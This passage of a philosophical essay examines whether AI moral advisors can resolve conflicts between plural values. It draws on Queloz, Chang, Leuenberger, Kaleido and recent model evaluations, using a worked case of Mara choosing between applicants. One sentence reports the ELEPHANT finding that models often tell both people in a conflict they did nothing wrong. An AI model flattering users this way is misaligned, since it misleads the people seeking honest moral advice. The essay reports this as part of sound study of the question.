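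If pluralists are right, the fixed weights a stated-values advisor uses are misleading. Mara could choose a weight for loyalty that gives a sensible answer about the placement, but she would have no reason to expect that weight to suit her next decision. Methods that weigh moral theories by credence also need a common scale.

Queloz concludes that moral truths are at least partly asystematic, meaning they don't all fit together into a consistent and coherent whole. An atlas that put Paris both west and east of Prague would contain a mistake. But Mara could be right both that she ought to help Tom's daughter, out of loyalty, and that she ought not to, out of fairness. If she chooses the stranger, she may still regret letting Tom down and feel that she owes him an explanation.

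A model therefore can't simply infer how Mara should resolve her next conflict from how she should resolve this one. METHAD's errors about patients who refuse treatment look like an example of this problem. But an unrepresentative set of training cases can cause similar errors in any subject, so METHAD's errors only weakly support Queloz.

His claim that moral truths can be inconsistent seems too strong. "Loyalty favours Tom's daughter" and "fairness favours the stranger" don't contradict each other, just as a flat can be both cheap and noisy. There would be a contradiction only if Mara ought, all things considered, both to choose Tom's daughter and not to. Regret doesn't show this, because people can regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly.

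The claim about coherence still holds despite this objection, and it is enough to support Queloz's conclusion about learning. A model could have every reason on both sides and still be unable to infer which should prevail. How far this limits the model depends on how many moral questions are like Mara's choice. Many moral judgements support each other. If it is wrong to mock one person's stammer, it is wrong to mock someone else's unless there is a relevant difference, and a model can extend judgements like that to new cases quite safely.

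### Why the person has to decide

According to Queloz, "What should I do?" can mean two things. It can mean "Which option do the relevant considerations favour?", which a friend or an LLM could answer. But suppose an advisor tells Mara that the considerations favour the stranger, and she believes it. She can still ask herself what she should now do, given that. Queloz thinks only the person who is going to act can answer this second question.

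Mara might try to avoid it by adopting a policy of doing whatever the advisor recommends. Queloz replies that she would still face questions such as whether to act now or later. This reply is not very strong, because she could ask the advisor those questions too. She would have to decide to follow each answer, but she could do so without working it out herself, just as a patient can decide to take the pills her doctor prescribes without working out the treatment.

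Queloz's better argument draws on Ruth Chang's account of hard choices. People usually assume that one option must be better than another, worse, or equally good. Chang adds a fourth possibility, that the two are "on a par". Queloz gives the example of choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting, each of which is better in some ways. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in consulting would settle the matter, but it often doesn't, and tossing a coin doesn't seem right either. The person has to consider which advantages matter more to her.

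Chang thinks that someone who commits herself to one career creates new reasons for choosing it. Queloz suggests that she may instead discover something about herself, and that nobody else can make this discovery for her. On both accounts, an advisor can inform her choice, but no amount of information can replace her own commitment or discovery.

This is persuasive for careers but less so for the placement, where the stranger also has something at stake. If he asks why he lost, "I discovered that loyalty matters more to me" is a poor answer. Queloz says that a decision should respond to moral considerations as well as be true to the person making it. But if those considerations don't favor either applicant, it is unclear why Mara's character should decide who gets the placement, rather than a rule both applicants could accept, or even a lottery.

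The argument also applies to human advisors, and Queloz accepts that people would have to make their own decisions even if all values were compatible. Conflicts between values just give them more to decide. Since an artificial moral advisor leaves the decision to its user, his conclusion doesn't rule out any of the main designs, but it does count against treating a recommendation as final.

### Leuenberger's objection to personalised advisors

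Leuenberger prefers a generalist advisor that exposes users to competing viewpoints, and she argues for it from Queloz's premises, which he himself calls counterintuitive. If the right choice depends partly on who Mara is, an advisor that knows her well might seem best placed to help. But as Hohnen-Ford and colleagues summarise Leuenberger's argument, personalised advisors extrapolate conservatively from a user's existing commitments, which leaves less room for moral development.

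Suppose Mara has put her friends first in nine earlier conflicts. If her values formed a system, the advisor might be able to infer a rule from those choices that also covers a tenth. Otherwise, it can only guess that she will do the same again. If it tells her that she is someone who puts friends first, she may do so again without asking whether this case is different.

This is a bigger problem for iSAGE's forecasts than for Lang's co-reasoning, in which Mara could argue that she has changed. But she would need evidence of the change, so Lang's advisor would still lean towards her old pattern.

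In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz develops Leuenberger's argument but adds that asystematicity limits generalist advisors too. His earlier paper suggests why. A generalist can conclude only that a certain act is the thing to do in a certain kind of situation. If no general ranking of values is correct, the advisor has no good basis for giving everyone the same answer to a hard choice. If it presents the competing views without choosing between them, Mara still has to decide.

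According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026), the exchange also dealt with "spurious systematicity", in which developers' corrections make a model's answers look orderly. For example, a developer could train a model always to put fairness above loyalty. Its answers would be consistent, and users might wrongly conclude from this that it had found the correct ranking.

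Queloz's reply seems right, but it doesn't make the two designs equally limited. A generalist can show Mara a view she hasn't considered, while a model of her past choices may only repeat them. The generalist does need some personal information. It can't advise her well about Tom unless it's told that he looked after her, because that affects what she owes him. An advisor could use facts like this without trying to predict what she values.

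Consulting more than one advisor wouldn't remove the limit either. *AI as IA* (2025) suggests that people might use different advisors for different goals and then balance their advice, perhaps with help from the moral one. If Mara's career advisor told her to please Tom because he is an important client, and her moral advisor told her to choose the stranger, she would have to weigh her career against fairness. An advisor that weighed them for her would need the common scale that pluralists say doesn't exist. Several mentors from different traditions would give her more arguments to consider, but she would still have to make the same decision.

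### Whether the argument needs realism

Queloz compares moral truths to a map of a landscape, which sounds realist. But he also suggests that many historical traditions produced this landscape, which most realists would deny. His argument about learning doesn't depend on either claim. A subjectivist can say that Mara's attitudes conflict and would still conflict if she were fully informed. A relativist can say the same about the standards of her community. An error theorist thinks there are no moral truths to fit together, but can agree that people's values don't form a system that software could complete by inference.

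Realists can also accept plural values. The realist W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that there are several basic duties with no fixed ranking. Queloz notes that the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell considers asystematicity fully compatible with realism about values. Most realists would reject only outright contradictions. They could say that Mara has good reasons on both sides but that at most one verdict about what she ought to do overall is true.

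One argument for asystematicity depends more on metaethics. Queloz says that history jumbled many moral traditions together, so anyone who thinks that moral truths are perfectly orderly has to explain where the order came from. This is a good argument if people's attitudes or traditions make moral claims true. A realist can answer that history explains only why people's moral beliefs are untidy. Doctors held contradictory beliefs about disease for centuries, even though the facts were consistent. The realist would still need some reason to think that the moral facts are orderly, so the historical argument alone does not settle the dispute.

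Kantians and utilitarians can reject Queloz's premises. Many Kantians think nobody can have a moral obligation to do the impossible, so two real obligations can never conflict. Utilitarians think a single value settles every conflict. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who favours utilitarianism, wrote in 2016 that people have to make their values "clear and consistent" before putting them into machines. Queloz explains why pluralists disagree but doesn't try to refute every alternative, so his conclusion holds only if pluralism is true.

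### How common hard choices are

Queloz follows Chang in describing hard choices as ubiquitous, but he supports this with examples and philosophical argument rather than a count. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, people hardly ever changed their answers in uncontroversial cases but sometimes did in controversial ones. They might waver because the patients are on a par, or because the question has a right answer but they find it difficult. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that plenty of moral choices are easy.

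Some choices also look hard only because a fact is missing. Mara may discover that Tom's daughter has already accepted another placement, or that the firm's rules bar staff from choosing between applicants they know. An advisor that finds such facts can settle the matter without anyone having to rank loyalty and fairness. But people rarely seek advice about easy choices, so conflicts between values are probably more common among the questions advisors receive than among moral decisions in general.

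### Evidence from current models

Queloz published his paper in early 2025, and some of what he wrote about LLMs may no longer hold. For example, he cited evidence that models contradict themselves in long conversations. Eponon and colleagues think such failures come from the models' architecture, not the subject matter. In their view, nothing in a neural network's design guarantees that it will combine familiar ideas reliably, in ethics or any other field.

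Part of their evidence is out of date. They cite models' persistent difficulty with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the original version. This result makes it harder to argue that the architecture prevents good reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the architecture guarantees it.

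The result does not refute Queloz either, because each puzzle has a correct answer that a solver can infer from the examples. He would expect models to improve more easily at such puzzles than at moral conflicts. It would be strong evidence against his argument if a model that had learned from some moral conflicts could reliably resolve very different ones. But researchers would need agreed answers to test this, and there are none for the hardest conflicts.

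Models often disagree with one another about ethics. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. It interprets the result as a set of different moral stances, each internally consistent. This fits the worry about spurious systematicity, since someone who uses only one model would see orderly answers and not know that another model orders the same values differently. But differences in training could produce this disagreement even if all moral truths formed one coherent system. The models' consistency also has limits. *ELEPHANT* found that models often tell both people in a conflict that they did nothing wrong.

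Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, written by a moral philosopher, is more favourable. It points out that models serving millions of users decide which requests to answer and which to deflect, and takes this as evidence that they are very capable at a certain kind of normative reasoning. Queloz could agree, because a model can recognise most dangerous requests without resolving a conflict between values that are on a par.

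### An advisor that sets out the conflict and stops

An advisor could respond to Queloz's argument by describing the conflict and leaving the user to decide what to do. Kim and Ahn mention a proposal in which identifying and presenting dilemmas are among an advisor's main roles. Queloz discusses a working example, Kaleido, which Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024. They trained it on about 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had listed for 31,000 situations. They had selected these situations from descriptions that people typed into the Delphi demo.

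If a user enters "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", Kaleido generates 100 considerations, such as honesty and the friend's wellbeing. It removes the irrelevant and repetitive ones, then estimates whether each remaining consideration supports or opposes the act. It also gives each one a relevance score between 0 and 1.

Queloz thinks such a list can usefully remind people of considerations they have overlooked. But Kaleido's score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in that situation. Even a better relevance score wouldn't measure how important loyalty is in Mara's choice. And if GPT-4 left out a value that matters, Kaleido wouldn't reliably recover it from the others.

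An advisor that only lists the competing considerations avoids deciding for the user, but it still needs a way to select them and to tell whether the conflict is a hard one. Colin's advisor might list Priya's health on one side and the firm's budget on the other, and he would probably take this as permission to refuse her leave. If he clearly owes her the leave, the advisor has misled him by presenting an easy case as a hard one. To avoid this, it needs a moral standard for recognising easy cases, and its designers need a source for that standard.

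When a choice really is hard, the advisor can do more than list considerations. It could look for an option that serves both values, such as giving the stranger the placement and introducing Tom's daughter to another firm. It could ask Mara whether she would be willing to explain her decision to both applicants. If she chooses the stranger, it could help her work out what to say to Tom.
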